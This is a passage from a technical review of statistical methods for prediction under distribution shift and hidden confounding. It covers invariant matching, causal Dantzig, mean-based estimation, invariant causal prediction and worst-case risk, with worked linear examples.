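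The same components can help detect a classifier that fails in the target domain. If a conditionally invariant classifier is wrong on 10% of target cases and another classifier disagrees with it on 40%, the other must be wrong on at least 30%. Wu and colleagues derive lower bounds on target risk from source labels and unlabelled target data. These bounds are only as reliable as the analyst's identification of the invariant components.

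### The invariant matching property

All these methods require either that the equation for Y change at most in its constant, or that some feature keep the same distribution given Y. But the causal coefficients may also change, as when a treatment works better in one hospital than in another. Du and Xiang (2022) found in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* that predicting some covariates from others can reveal such a change. They developed the theory in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022).

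Their main example has two causes and one effect:

Y = aX1 + X2 + ε_Y

X3 = Y + X1 + ε_3

X1, X2 and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The coefficient a varies between environments and is unknown in the target. The best prediction of Y from all three covariates is

½(a − 1)X1 + ½X2 + ½X3

which cannot be computed without a. But the best prediction of X3 from the two causes is (1 + a)X1 + X2, and the analyst can estimate it from target covariates alone. Call this prediction X̂3. Substituting it gives

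½X̂3 − X1 + ½X3

and a has disappeared from the weights. The weights 1/2, −1 and 1/2 are the same in every environment, so the analyst can learn them by regressing Y on the covariates and X̂3 in the pooled sources. In the target, the analyst recomputes X̂3 and applies the same weights.

Suppose a is 1 in the source and −2 in the target. The source fit has slope (0, 1/2, 1/2) and a target risk of 2.75. The target covariates give X̂3 = −X1 + X2, and the matching formula produces the correct slope (−3/2, 1/2, 1/2), with a risk of 0.5. The component X3 − X1, which equals Y + ε_3, is conditionally invariant, but using it alone as the prediction would give a risk of 1. Matching does better because it also uses the causes of Y to predict Y.

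In general, a set of covariates X_S, a covariate X_k and a set X_R have the invariant matching property if

E[Y | X_S] = λE[X_k | X_R] + ηᵀX

with the same λ and η in every environment, where E denotes the best linear prediction. The reason it can hold is that the part of Y explained by its causes passes into its effects. If that part changes, predictions of an effect from earlier variables change with it. Du and Xiang prove that two source environments are enough to determine λ and η for a given matching relation, provided that the regression of X_k on X_R differs between them. With identical regressions, the extra predictor would be a fixed combination of covariates already in the model.

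The method can handle mixed prediction without a known graph by searching for relations that stay constant across the sources, but it makes substantial assumptions. Y must directly affect at least one covariate. The theory also assumes independent noise terms and a causal graph without cycles, although the method works in one cyclic example. The effect used for matching must keep its coefficients and noise mean. If X3 acquired a constant bias in the target, X̂3 would absorb it, and the analyst would mistake it for a change in Y.

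The best weight on X3 depends on the noise variance of Y, so the formula above no longer holds when that variance changes. Du and Xiang show that a weaker relation can still hold, which predicts Y only from its causes. They take an effect of Y that no other direct effect of Y influences, and predict it from all the covariates that are not downstream of Y. In the example, the relation is X̂3 − X1 = aX1 + X2, which recovers the new causal equation in full. The predictor's risk is then the noise variance of Y, because it does not use an individual's own value of X3.

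### Matching for categorical outcomes

In November 2026, Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extended matching to categories. Take two classes, one direct effect X2 of Y, and one other covariate X1 that may influence both. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the average values of X2 in the two classes when X1 = x. If the mechanism that generates X2 is stable, the analyst can estimate both functions from the sources. In the target,

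E_t[X2 | x] = g₁(x)p(x) + g₂(x)(1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the unknown probability of the first class. Target covariates supply the left side, so

p(x) = (E_t[X2 | x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

If, at some value of X1, X2 averages 10 in the first class, 4 in the second, and 7 among target cases, the two classes are equally likely among those target cases. This holds even if the way Y depends on its causes has changed arbitrarily, and even if Y has hidden causes, as long as they do not also affect X2.

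With L classes there are L − 1 unknown probabilities at each x, so the analyst needs L − 1 direct effects of Y with stable mechanisms. The matrix of their class averages, with a row of ones added because probabilities sum to one, must be invertible. The conditioning covariates must include the other causes of these effects and exclude anything downstream of Y. Goddard and Xiang bound the target risk with terms for departures from stability, estimation error and sample size. When only one suitable effect is available, they assume a multinomial logistic form for the probabilities, a workaround they describe as heuristic.

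An analyst who does not know the graph must search over pairs of covariate sets, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of covariates. The search favours pairs with a low estimated target risk and penalizes those for which the average noise of the chosen effects differs between sources. It can check stability only across the sources, so it cannot detect a mechanism that changes only in the target.

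The classifier uses the effects of Y only through their averages and ignores their values for the individual case. In the linear example, this means predicting from X1 and X2 alone instead of from all three covariates. The difference matters most when the causes are weak predictors of Y. If Y were a category measured by the two gauges, there would be no covariates to condition on, and the method would recover only the class proportions.

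## Hidden confounding: estimating the causal and the confounded part separately

Chen and Bühlmann's method for mixed prediction first regresses out the known causes of Y. This works only if no hidden variable affects both those causes and Y, but often one does. For example, if an undiagnosed illness makes patients less active and more likely to die, a regression of mortality on activity mixes the effect of activity with the effect of the illness.

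An analyst can build a predictor for the target without measuring the hidden variable. Under additive interventions on the covariates, the target optimum depends only on μ_t and Σ_t, which can be estimated from unlabelled target covariates, and on ω, K and the mean of the noise, which must be estimated from the sources. A single source is not enough to determine ω and K, because the relation c_s = Σ_sω + K gives only d equations for 2d unknowns. The target-covariance plug-in avoids this problem by assuming ω = 0, so that K equals c_s. Without that assumption, the analyst needs more environments.

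### One covariate, two sources

Take the earlier one-covariate model with a hidden cause, now written H, and set ω = 1:

X = H + W + a

Y = X + H + U

H, W and U are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so K is 1 and the noise of Y, which is H + U, has variance 2. The shock a differs between environments. The first source has no shock, so X has variance 2. In the second source, a shock of variance 2 raises the variance of X to 4.

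The covariances of X with Y are 3 and 5. Each covariance equals ω times the variance of X plus K, so the points (2, 3) and (4, 5) lie on a line with slope ω = (5 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1 and intercept K = 3 − 2 = 1. If the variance of X is 10 in the target, extrapolating this line gives a covariance of 11 there without using any target outcomes. The best slope is then 11/10 = 1.1, and its risk is 2 − 1/10 = 1.9.

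The table gives the risks for several target variances.

| Predictor | Slope | Variance 2 | Variance 4 | Variance 8 | Variance 10 | Variance 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source's fit | 1.5 | 1.500 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 3.500 | 11.000 |
| Second source's fit | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.750 | 2.000 | 2.125 | 4.000 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Target optimum | 1 + 1/variance | 1.500 | 1.750 | 1.875 | 1.900 | 1.975 |

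The causal coefficient beats the first source's fit only when the target variance exceeds 4, and the second source's fit only when it exceeds 8. If X has variance v_s in the source and v_t in the target, the source fit has slope ω + K/v_s and excess target risk (K/v_s − K/v_t)²v_t. The causal coefficient has excess target risk K²/v_t. The source fit's excess risk is smaller exactly when |v_t/v_s − 1| < 1, or v_t < 2v_s. This threshold doesn't depend on ω or K, so an analyst who has to choose between these two slopes should keep the source fit until the variance of the covariate has doubled, however strong the confounding.

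A similar rule holds for several covariates. With δ = β_s − ω and unchanged means, the excess target risk of the source fit is

δᵀ(Σ_t − 2Σ_s)δ + KᵀΣ_t⁻¹K

and the second term alone is the excess risk of the causal coefficients. The source fit is therefore better as long as the variance of δᵀX, the non-causal part of its prediction, is less than twice as large in the target as in the source.

### Causal Dantzig

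The subtraction in the example works for any number of covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues built their estimator, causal Dantzig, on it. For two environments with n₁ and n₂ records, define

Ĝ = (1/n₁) Σ₁ xxᵀ − (1/n₂) Σ₂ xxᵀ

Ẑ = (1/n₁) Σ₁ xy − (1/n₂) Σ₂ xy

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ here denote sums over the records of each environment. At the true ω, the average of x(y − ωᵀx) has the same expected value in both environments, so Ẑ − Ĝω has mean zero. Solving for ω gives

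ω̂ = Ĝ⁻¹Ẑ

This is the least-squares formula with each average replaced by a difference of averages. The paper is about causal effects and does not go beyond estimating ω̂. To make predictions, an analyst can then estimate K by averaging x(y − ω̂ᵀx) over all records.

One of the paper's examples has a hidden common cause H, one cause of Y and two effects:

X2 = H + e2

Y = X2 + H + e_Y

X1 = Y + X2 + e1

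X3 = X1 + H + e3

H and e_Y have variance 1. The three covariate errors have variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The causal coefficients are (0, 1, 0), so the second covariate is the only one that causes Y. Exact least squares gives (3/7, 0, 1/7) in the first environment, with no weight on that cause, and about (0.18, 0.53, 0.12) in the second. From 1,000 records per environment, causal Dantzig estimated (−0.04, 1.00, 0.03). K is (4, 1, 5). The first and third covariates are effects of Y and have causal coefficients of zero, but a predictor should still use them because their residual covariances are large.

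The estimator requires Ĝ to be invertible, and it can recover ω in large samples only if G, the expected value of Ĝ, is also invertible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues translate this into a condition on the interventions, assuming that one environment has no shocks and that, in the others, no shock is an exact linear combination of the rest. The environments then determine ω if and only if every covariate receives a direct shock in at least one of them. Shocking only the causes of Y is not enough, because the analyst doesn't know which covariates are the causes. Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates.

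With more than two environments, the analyst can pool them into two groups or compare each one with the average of the others and minimize the largest discrepancy. Pooling gives less noisy averages if the environments within a group are alike. If they have different strong shocks, pooling can average out the differences the method relies on.

Raw second moments contain the squared means, so a mean shift also contributes to Ĝ, but using the shift this way is valid only if the equation for Y has no intercept. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend centring the data by subtracting the average of the environment means from every record, which removes the intercept and is supposed to keep the information in the mean shifts. With exactly two environments, Ĝ loses that information because the centred means are equal and opposite, so their products are identical and only the difference in covariances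 remains.

For confidence intervals, let V_e be the covariance matrix of G⁻¹Xε_Y in environment e. If the variables have finite fourth moments and the relevant matrices are invertible, ω̂ is approximately normal in large samples, with mean ω and covariance matrix

V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂

The analyst estimates V_e by replacing G with Ĝ and ε_Y with the residual. A 95% interval for a coefficient is its estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In a simulation with two covariates and five hidden factors, these intervals contained the true value 93% of the time with 50 records in total and 96% with 1,000. However, the intervals from 50 records were too wide to be useful, with an average length of 66, compared with 0.18 for 1,000 records.

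### Many covariates

When there are more covariates than records, Ĝ has no inverse. The regularized version of causal Dantzig then looks for the smallest coefficients that nearly satisfy the equations:

minimize Σ_k |β_k| subject to every entry of |Ẑ − Ĝβ| being at most λ

This is a linear program whose solutions tend to have many coefficients at exactly zero. The method is named after the Dantzig selector of Candès and Tao, which has the same form for ordinary regression.

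The guarantee relies on few covariates being direct causes of Y. Let n be the smaller of the two sample sizes. For centred Gaussian variables and λ = 5C√(log d / n), where C bounds the noise and covariate standard deviations multiplied together, the error of the worst coefficient is, with probability approaching 1, at most

(10C/κ) √(log d / n)

The bound depends on the number of covariates only through its logarithm. The difficulty is that κ, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the causal cone invertibility factor, can be small. It measures how far Ĝ can shrink a vector whose weight lies mostly on the true causes. If the environments barely differ, κ is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful, however many records there are. G need not be invertible. For instance, if the covariates fall into two uncorrelated blocks and all the causes are in one of them, it is enough for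 the shocks to make that block's part of G invertible.

In practice the authors choose λ by cross-validation, because its theoretical value depends on unknown variances. As a shortcut, they also suggest running the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and applying causal Dantzig only to the covariates it keeps. They justify this by showing that, in an acyclic Gaussian model without exact cancellations, the full population regression gives every direct cause and direct effect of Y a nonzero coefficient. The shortcut invalidates the usual p-values, since the same data are used to select the covariates. For prediction, it also matters that K need not be sparse even when Y has few causes.

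### Prediction when the environments do not determine ω

If some covariates never receive a shock, the equation Gβ = Z has many solutions, and the data cannot show which one is causal. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their identification theorem, each solution's prediction error has the same distribution across all sources. That distribution also holds in any new environment whose additive shocks, however large, fall only on covariates that were shocked in some source.

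This is because two solutions can differ only in directions that the shocks never reach. If the sources in the gauge model differ only by an independent shock on the first gauge, the covariance of each gauge with Y is the same in both sources, so every solution has the form (0, w), with w free. The causal solution, w = 0, has a risk of 1, while w = 1/2 has a risk of 1/2. Both risks stay constant however badly the first gauge is disturbed. A solution can therefore have a constant error and still predict poorly. The regularized estimator would pick w = 0, the worse of these two solutions, because it has smaller coefficients.

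Adding the residual covariance removes this arbitrariness. Take any solution (0, w) and compute the K that belongs to it, which is (1 − w, 1 − 2w). If the shock on the first gauge has variance 1 in the target, Σ_t is [[3, 1], [1, 2]], and the adapted slope is

(0, w) + Σ_t⁻¹(1 − w, 1 − 2w) = (1/5, 2/5)

for every w. This is the target optimum. The same cancellation occurs in general. If ω is replaced by ω + v with Gv = 0, the adapted slope changes by Σ_t⁻¹(Σ_t − Σ_s)v, which is zero as long as the target has no shocks in directions that the sources left alone. This follows from the formulas and is not a result in the paper, but it means that prediction makes weaker demands on the sources than causal inference does. An analyst can fail to learn what causes Y and still adapt correctly to disturbances of a familiar kind.

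### Estimating ω from environment means

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Under Hidden Confounding*, the retitled March 2025 revision of their *Generative Invariance* paper, estimate both parts with prediction as the aim. They take ω from the means of the sources instead of the covariances. If the noise of Y has mean zero everywhere, the confounding averages out within each source and leaves

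E_z[Y] = ωᵀμ_z

for source z. Write x̄_z and ȳ_z for the sample means of source z, n_z for its number of records and N for the total. The estimators are

ω̂ = (Σ_z n_z x̄_z x̄_zᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_z n_z x̄_z ȳ_z

K̂ = (1/N) Σ_i x_i(y_i − ω̂ᵀx_i)

The first is a weighted regression of the average outcomes on the average covariates, with one data point per source. It resembles two-stage least squares, the standard method of instrumental-variable regression, with the source labels as instruments. An instrument is a variable that moves the covariates but affects Y only through them. The second estimator measures what the residuals still share with the covariates. The target covariates then enter through their sample mean and covariance matrix, and the prediction is

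ω̂ᵀx + K̂ᵀΣ̂_t⁻¹(x − x̄_t)

A single regression of Y on the covariates and their deviations from the source mean estimates both parts. The coefficients on the covariates are ω̂. The coefficients on the deviations capture the confounded part, and multiplying them by the average within-source covariance matrix gives K̂. The method has no tuning parameters and doesn't require a reference source.

The formula for ω̂ requires an invertible matrix, so the source means must span the covariate space. This requires at least d sources, and the analyst can check the condition using the covariates. If the equation for Y has an intercept, the constant counts as another covariate, and the formula requires at least d + 1 sources. With 20 covariates and an intercept, that means at least 21 sources with suitably different means, whereas causal Dantzig could work with two sources whose covariance matrices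 differ in every direction.

The paper's theory also restricts K, because the residual variance σ_Y² − KᵀΣ_e⁻¹K has to be positive in every environment, including the target. Here σ_Y² is the noise variance of Y. In the one-covariate example, this rules out a target variance of 1/2 or less. If the target covariates clearly violate the restriction, either the model is wrong or the estimates are too noisy to use.

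#### The case of a single source

García Meixide and Ríos Insua present it as an advantage that their method needs only one source when there is a single covariate with a nonzero mean. The estimate is then ȳ/x̄. This works because the model has no intercept, so the line passes through the origin and the point (x̄, ȳ) is enough to determine its slope.

If X has mean 2 in the first source of the example and the true equation is Y = 1 + X + H + U, then Y has mean 3 and the method returns ω = 3/2. The estimate of K becomes 3 − (3/2)·2 = 0. The analyst would conclude that there is no confounding and use the uncorrected source slope of 1.5 in every target. More data from the same source would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The result also depends on the zero point of X's scale, so converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin would change the estimated effect. The authors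 state that a model with an intercept needs at least two sources with different means. Their one-source result is therefore useful only when there are good grounds for assuming an intercept of zero.

#### Accuracy in large samples

Substituting the model into the formula for ω̂ gives the estimation error exactly:

ω̂ − ω = (Σ_z n_z x̄_z x̄_zᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_z n_z x̄_z ε̄_z

where ε̄_z is the average noise in source z. For independent records, ω̂ is therefore approximately normal in large samples, with covariance matrix

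σ_Y²Φ⁻¹/N, where Φ = (1/N) Σ_z n_z μ_zμ_zᵀ

García Meixide and Ríos Insua print a more complicated matrix, with terms that involve μ_zᵀω, K and the covariance of X. Their proof omits the sampling error of the covariate means times the mean outcome, which is as large as the terms it keeps. Restoring it makes the extra terms cancel. ω̂ is still asymptotically normal, but intervals based on the printed matrix can have the wrong width. Their efficiency comparison with causal Dantzig can also be wrong, and their procedure for choosing among combinations of sources uses the same matrix.

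They also give a finite-sample bound on the error, of order √(d/n_z) for the smallest source. The bound fails with probability at most 12Z·exp(−cd), where Z is the number of sources and c is a constant. This limit shrinks as covariates are added but not as records are added, so with three or four covariates the bound may guarantee nothing.

#### Means or covariances

The better estimate of ω depends on how the sources differ. In the one-covariate example with Gaussian variables and n records per source, causal Dantzig's estimate has a variance of about 3.5/n. The estimate from means, with an intercept, has a variance of about 4/(nΔ²), where Δ is the difference between the source means. The estimate from means therefore has the lower variance when the source means differ by more than about 1.07.

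Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated both situations with a causal effect of 2. When the second environment raised the mean of X by 2 and left its variance unchanged, instrumental-variable regression had a mean squared error of 0.07 with 20 records per environment, compared with 0.46 for causal Dantzig. With 100 records, both methods had an error of 0.01. When the mean rose by only 0.5 but the variance also increased, causal Dantzig again had an error of 0.01 with 100 records, while instrumental-variable regression had an error of about 1,863 because it divides by a difference in means that sampling error can bring close to zero.

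An analyst whose sources differ in both respects can compute both estimates. They rest on different assumptions, so a clear disagreement is a warning.

### What breaks the separation

The most serious threat is a shock to the hidden cause. In the two-source example, if the variance of X rises from 2 to 4 in the second source because the variance of H rises from 1 to 3, the covariance of X with Y is 7 instead of 5. Subtraction then gives ω = (7 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 2 and K = 3 − 4 = −1. If an ordinary shock raises the variance of X to 10 in the target, the adapted slope is 1.9 and its risk is 8.3, compared with 3.5 for the first source's uncorrected fit.

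The second moments of the two sources would not reveal the mistake. Y − 2X equals U − W, which does not contain H, so its variance and its covariance with X are the same in both sources. The data therefore fit a model with a causal effect of 2 perfectly. A third source with an ordinary shock could expose the problem, because its covariance between X and Y, plotted against its variance of X, would not lie on the line through the other two sources. The estimate from means could also expose it if the source means differed for some other reason, since changing the variance of H does not change the means.

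The reverse happens if the hidden cause shifts by a constant. If H is 1 higher throughout the second source, the mean of X rises by 1 and the mean of Y by 2, so the means give ω = 2. The covariances are unaffected and still give the right answer. Adding a constant directly to Y also biases the estimate from means. Random shocks to Y change K only if Y affects the covariates. García Meixide and Ríos Insua describe their predictions as valid under arbitrary interventions, but this is true only of interventions that leave K and the equation for Y unchanged. Their method still works if the noise variance of Y changes, as long as K doesn't.

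If the confounder itself has shifted, the analyst needs some measurement related to it. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats the case where the domains differ only because the distribution of a hidden confounder has changed. It shows that proxies, observed variables that carry information about the confounder, can make adaptation possible without reconstructing the confounder. In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) allow the causal effect to differ between domains as well. For discrete or categorical variables, they estimate the effect in the target domain when the analyst observes only the proxy there.

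Changed structural weights cause a different error. Suppose the target is like the first source except that the instrument reports twice the true value of X. The best slope falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The readings have a variance of 8, which the method attributes to an added shock, so it uses a slope of 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. Its risk is 2.625, against an optimum of 1.5. The correction still improves on the source fit, which would have a risk of 6, but this improvement isn't guaranteed when structural weights change.

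Even when every assumption holds, the sources may differ too little for a reliable estimate. Causal Dantzig divides by the difference between the source variances, which would be 0.2 instead of 2 if the second source's variance were 2.2 instead of 4. With 1,000 records per source, the sampling error of that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the estimate would be close to meaningless. With 10,000 records per source, the expected excess risk at a target variance of 10 is about 0.16, more than the 0.10 an analyst would lose by knowing ω exactly and ignoring K. With source variances of 2 and 4, the same number of records gives an expected excess risk of about 0.002.

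### Selecting causes with mixed-integer programming

To allow for hidden variables, Causal Dantzig restricts how the environments may differ. The main model in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) instead allows any intervention that leaves the equation and noise of Y unchanged, but assumes that the noise is independent of the causes. The method searches for a set of covariates whose least-squares coefficients and prediction risk are both the same in every environment. The true set of causes has this property.

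With hidden confounding, the regression of Y on its causes can differ between sources. In the one-covariate example, X is the only cause of Y, yet its least-squares slope is 1.5 in one source and 1.25 in the other, and the risks are 1.5 and 1.75. A test for equal coefficients would therefore reject X, the correct answer. An extension to latent confounding uses a different measure of invariance for this reason. The residual covariance, for example, stays constant in this model.

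Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to search the subsets of covariates without testing each one. There are 2^d subsets of d covariates, over a million for 20 covariates. They represent the inclusion of each covariate by a variable that is 0 or 1, and write the search as an optimization problem that becomes convex when those variables may take values between 0 and 1. A solver can then discard whole families of subsets at once and bound how far its best solution is from the optimum. They argue that regularized causal Dantzig, by contrast, shrinks its coefficients and can select the wrong covariates.

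The method has two uses. If the environments are varied enough, it estimates the full set of causes by minimizing prediction error plus a penalty for lack of invariance. If the environments may not be varied enough, it tests one covariate at a time by finding the most invariant set that excludes it. When even that set is clearly not invariant, the covariate must be a cause. The second use matters because several sets can be invariant. In the earlier example, least squares gave (1.6, 1.2, 0.4) in all three environments and the risk was also constant, so the set that includes X3, an effect, is as invariant as the set without it.

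### Outstrumental variable regression

All the estimators above require the distribution of the covariates X to shift between sources and the outcome's relation to the confounder to stay the same. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) instead allows the distribution of X to be the same everywhere, but requires the confounder's influence on Y to change. Only the causal effect must be constant, and the intercept may differ between environments.

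In their simplest model, Y = ωX + λ_eH + U, where λ_e differs between two environments and the joint distribution of H and X does not. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the mean of Y at each value of X in each environment. It equals ωx + λ_e E[H | X = x].
2. Subtract one environment's curve from the other's. The causal part cancels, which leaves the contrast C(x) = (λ₂ − λ₁) E[H | X = x].
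3. Regress Y on X while adjusting for C(X) and the environment.

Suppose X is a dose of 0, 1 or 2, each equally common in both environments. The average outcomes are 0, 2 and 3 in the first environment and 0, 3 and 4 in the second. Least squares gives slopes of 1.5 and 2. Causal Dantzig cannot estimate the effect because the covariate's distribution is identical in both environments. The difference in average outcome between environments is 0 at dose 0 and 1 at the other two doses, which suggests that doses 1 and 2 share the same confounding. Comparing those two doses gives an effect of 1 in each environment.

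The word "suggests" marks the main assumption. Schur and colleagues call it the inclusion restriction, and it requires that the contrast determine the confounding bias in the reference environment. Any part of the bias that is the same in all environments cancels in step 2 and escapes the adjustment. The restriction holds, for example, if one environment happens to be free of confounding bias, even if the analyst doesn't know which. Observational data cannot verify it. If it fails, the error in ω is at most

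δ/√m

where δ² is the average variance in the reference bias that the contrast leaves unexplained, and m is the smallest variance that any unit-length combination of covariates retains after the adjustment.

The method also requires m to be positive, which rules out the linear Gaussian case. If H and X are jointly Gaussian, E[H | X = x] is a linear function of x. With one covariate, the contrast then determines x, so adjusting for it leaves no variation for estimating the effect. With several covariates, the same happens in every direction that predicts H. Outstrumental variable regression therefore needs a curved or stepped relation between the covariates and the confounder, whereas causal Dantzig needs only second moments.

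Estimation error creates a similar problem. If the true contrast is zero everywhere but the estimated one has a tiny slope, x can be recovered exactly from the estimate, so the adjustment again removes everything. Schur and colleagues add random noise to the estimated contrast, on the scale of its uncertainty, and prove that the resulting estimator is consistent under regularity conditions.

The method assumes that the confounder's influence on Y varies between environments, so the analyst cannot estimate K for the target domain from source data or unlabelled target covariates. The analyst can estimate ω but not the correction KᵀΣ_t⁻¹(x − μ_t). Unless large shocks make that correction negligible, the analyst needs target outcomes to estimate it.

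## When an invariant predictor is optimal: unknown targets and worst-case risk

DIP, CIRM, the target-covariance plug-in and the adapted slope ω + Σ_t⁻¹K all use covariates from the target. An analyst who must choose a predictor before the target is known has no such data, as when a manufacturer ships one model to many hospitals. The analyst can either rely only on relations that should hold in every domain, or decide how large a shift to guard against and minimize the worst-case risk over shifts up to that size.

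### Invariant subsets

A set of covariates X_S is an invariant subset if the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment. (The conditionally invariant components behind CIP reverse the roles: there the distribution of the covariates given Y stays the same.) In a linear model this means

Y = α₀ + αᵀX_S + ε

where ε is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every environment. Least squares on X_S then has the same coefficients and the same risk everywhere.

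*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves that the direct causes of Y form an invariant subset if no intervention acts on Y and the noise of Y is independent of those causes. Interventions may change the covariates in any way, even by altering the equations that link them, which the theory of mean matching does not allow. A set that contains only some of the direct causes, or indirect causes in place of direct ones, need not be invariant.

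Other sets can be invariant too. If shocks hit only the first of the two gauges, the second gauge alone is an invariant subset. So is the empty set, because the distribution of Y does not change. Some systems have no invariant subset. In the one-covariate example, hidden confounding makes the slope on X differ between the sources, so {X} is not invariant. Neither is the empty set, because the variance of Y is 6 in one source and 8 in the other.

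### Testing across sources

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, searches for causes by testing every subset S of the predictors. The null hypothesis for each S is that some linear function of X_S leaves a residual that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in all sources. The method returns the intersection of the subsets that pass. The true set of causes passes with high probability, and whenever it does, the intersection contains only causes.

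In one example, the two environments are unperturbed yeast cells and cells in which experimenters have knocked out various genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout cells, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. The two groups no longer differ significantly after conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so the set containing that gene passes.

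The intersection answers a causal question cautiously, but it often predicts poorly. If all the sources are identical, every subset of jointly Gaussian covariates passes, including the empty set, so the intersection is empty and the prediction is the mean of Y. To avoid this, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, regress Y on each subset in the pooled sources, test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every source, and keep the subset with the lowest validation error among those that pass. With identical sources, this selects all the covariates.

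For Gaussian data they suggest testing only whether the residuals have equal variances across sources, arguing that an intercept makes the means zero. But a single intercept fitted to the pooled data makes only the overall mean zero. If the first gauge reads 1 too high in one source, a regression on that gauge leaves residuals with equal variances but different means, and a test of variances would accept the regression as invariant. Their alternative, a general test of whether the residuals depend on the source, does not have this weakness.

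Passing an invariance test is weak evidence that a subset of covariates will be invariant in the target. With few records, the test may miss a change in a relation, and choosing the accepted subset with the lowest error then favours subsets that exploit an unstable covariate. A covariate that never shifted in the sources also passes, even if it shifts in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that invariance in the target is a separate assumption that cannot be tested with source data.

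These searches need outcomes from every source. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, relax this requirement by filling in missing outcomes with a prediction model and using the labelled cases to correct for that model's errors. They also make a weaker assumption, that only the mean of Y given X_S must be the same linear function in all environments. This keeps the coefficients constant, although the risk may vary.

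### Reasoning about the graph

An analyst who knows the causal graph can find invariant subsets without testing. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, add a variable C to the graph that is 0 in the sources and 1 in the target, with arrows to whatever the target intervention affects. A set of covariates is invariant if it separates C from Y, meaning it blocks every path between them. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain or on a common cause blocks the path through it. A path with two arrows meeting at a variable is blocked unless the analyst conditions on that variable or one of its effects.

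Their first example has the chain X1 → Y → X3, and C affects both X1 and X3. Conditioning on X1 blocks the path C → X1 → Y, and leaving X3 out of the regression keeps the path C → X3 ← Y blocked, so the set {X1} is safe. X3 is the better predictor in the source, but adding it opens the second path.

The same example shows how testing across sources can mislead. Suppose the sources differ only through interventions on X1. Y then has the same relation to X1 and X3 together in every source, so a test accepts both covariates, but X3 shifts for the first time in the target. Magliacane and colleagues avoid this mistake by working out which graphs are possible. If a second context variable C₂ is related to Y but independent of it given X1, and independent of X3 given Y, then Y depends on X1 without hidden confounding and X3 lies downstream of Y. Together with the assumption that C has no direct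 effect on Y, this implies that {X1} separates C from Y.

The method uses an automated theorem prover to look for a provably separating set, and makes no prediction if it finds none. It uses unlabelled target covariates as well as source data. It assumes that the independences involving Y in the sources also hold in the target, and that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Heavy computation limits it to about seven variables on a laptop.

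The regression function on a separating set is the same in source and target, but the risk can differ. If outcomes are harder to predict for sicker patients and the target has more of them, the risk is higher in the target. Magliacane and colleagues conclude that the risks are equal, which requires a further condition, such as noise that is independent of X_S. The linear model above meets this condition.

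### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that regression on an invariant subset is the best choice against a sufficiently powerful adversary. Let X_S be an invariant subset that satisfies the linear equation above, and let 𝒫 be the set of all targets in which Y given X_S has the same distribution as in the sources. (There is also a technical condition on densities.) The least-squares slope on X_S, with zeros for all other covariates, then solves

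minimize over β the largest value of E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²] over all P in 𝒫

The proof compares the regression with an arbitrary rival f, which may use every covariate:

1. Take any target Q in 𝒫 and construct a second target P from it. Keep the joint distribution of X_S and Y, but draw the other covariates independently of both. Since Y given X_S has not changed, P also belongs to 𝒫.
2. In P, the other covariates contain no information about Y. For each fixed value of them, f is just a function of X_S, and no function of X_S has a lower risk than the regression on X_S.
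3. The regression has the same risk in P as in Q, because that risk depends only on X_S and Y. The rival's risk in P is therefore at least the regression's risk in Q.

Every target thus has a counterpart in which the rival predictor's risk is at least as high as the regression's risk in the original target, so the rival's worst-case risk cannot be lower than the regression's.

The argument depends on its first step, which requires an adversary who can cut every link between Y and the covariates outside the subset. In the gauge example, where the invariant subset is {X2}, the adversary would have to replace the first gauge with a random number generator. An additive shock does not cut the link, because a disturbed gauge still measures Y, only less accurately.

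If the shocks can be arbitrarily large, regression on the second gauge alone is still optimal, because any nonzero weight on the first gauge makes the risk unbounded. If the shock variance is at most 1, a different slope does better. The risk of any given slope never falls as the variance grows, so the worst case is a variance of exactly 1. The best slope for that case is (1/5, 2/5), which has a worst-case risk of 2/5, compared with 1/2 for regression on the second gauge alone.

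The theorem also does not determine which invariant subset to use, because 𝒫 depends on the subset. For example, regression on the second gauge is optimal against an adversary who must preserve the relation between Y and that gauge, while a constant prediction is optimal against one who need only preserve the distribution of Y. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a graphical condition under which using all the stable information is the right choice, and a counterexample in which the condition fails and a smaller set is more robust. In general, it proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

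Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also describe a case in which an invariant predictor can have lower average risk than least squares on the pooled sources. Y depends linearly on X_S with noise variance σ², and another covariate is Z = gY + noise, where g varies randomly between domains. The invariant regression uses only X_S and has risk σ² in every domain. If g has mean zero, pooled least squares has an average target risk of at least σ². If g has a nonzero mean, the invariant regression has the lower average risk only when g varies enough.

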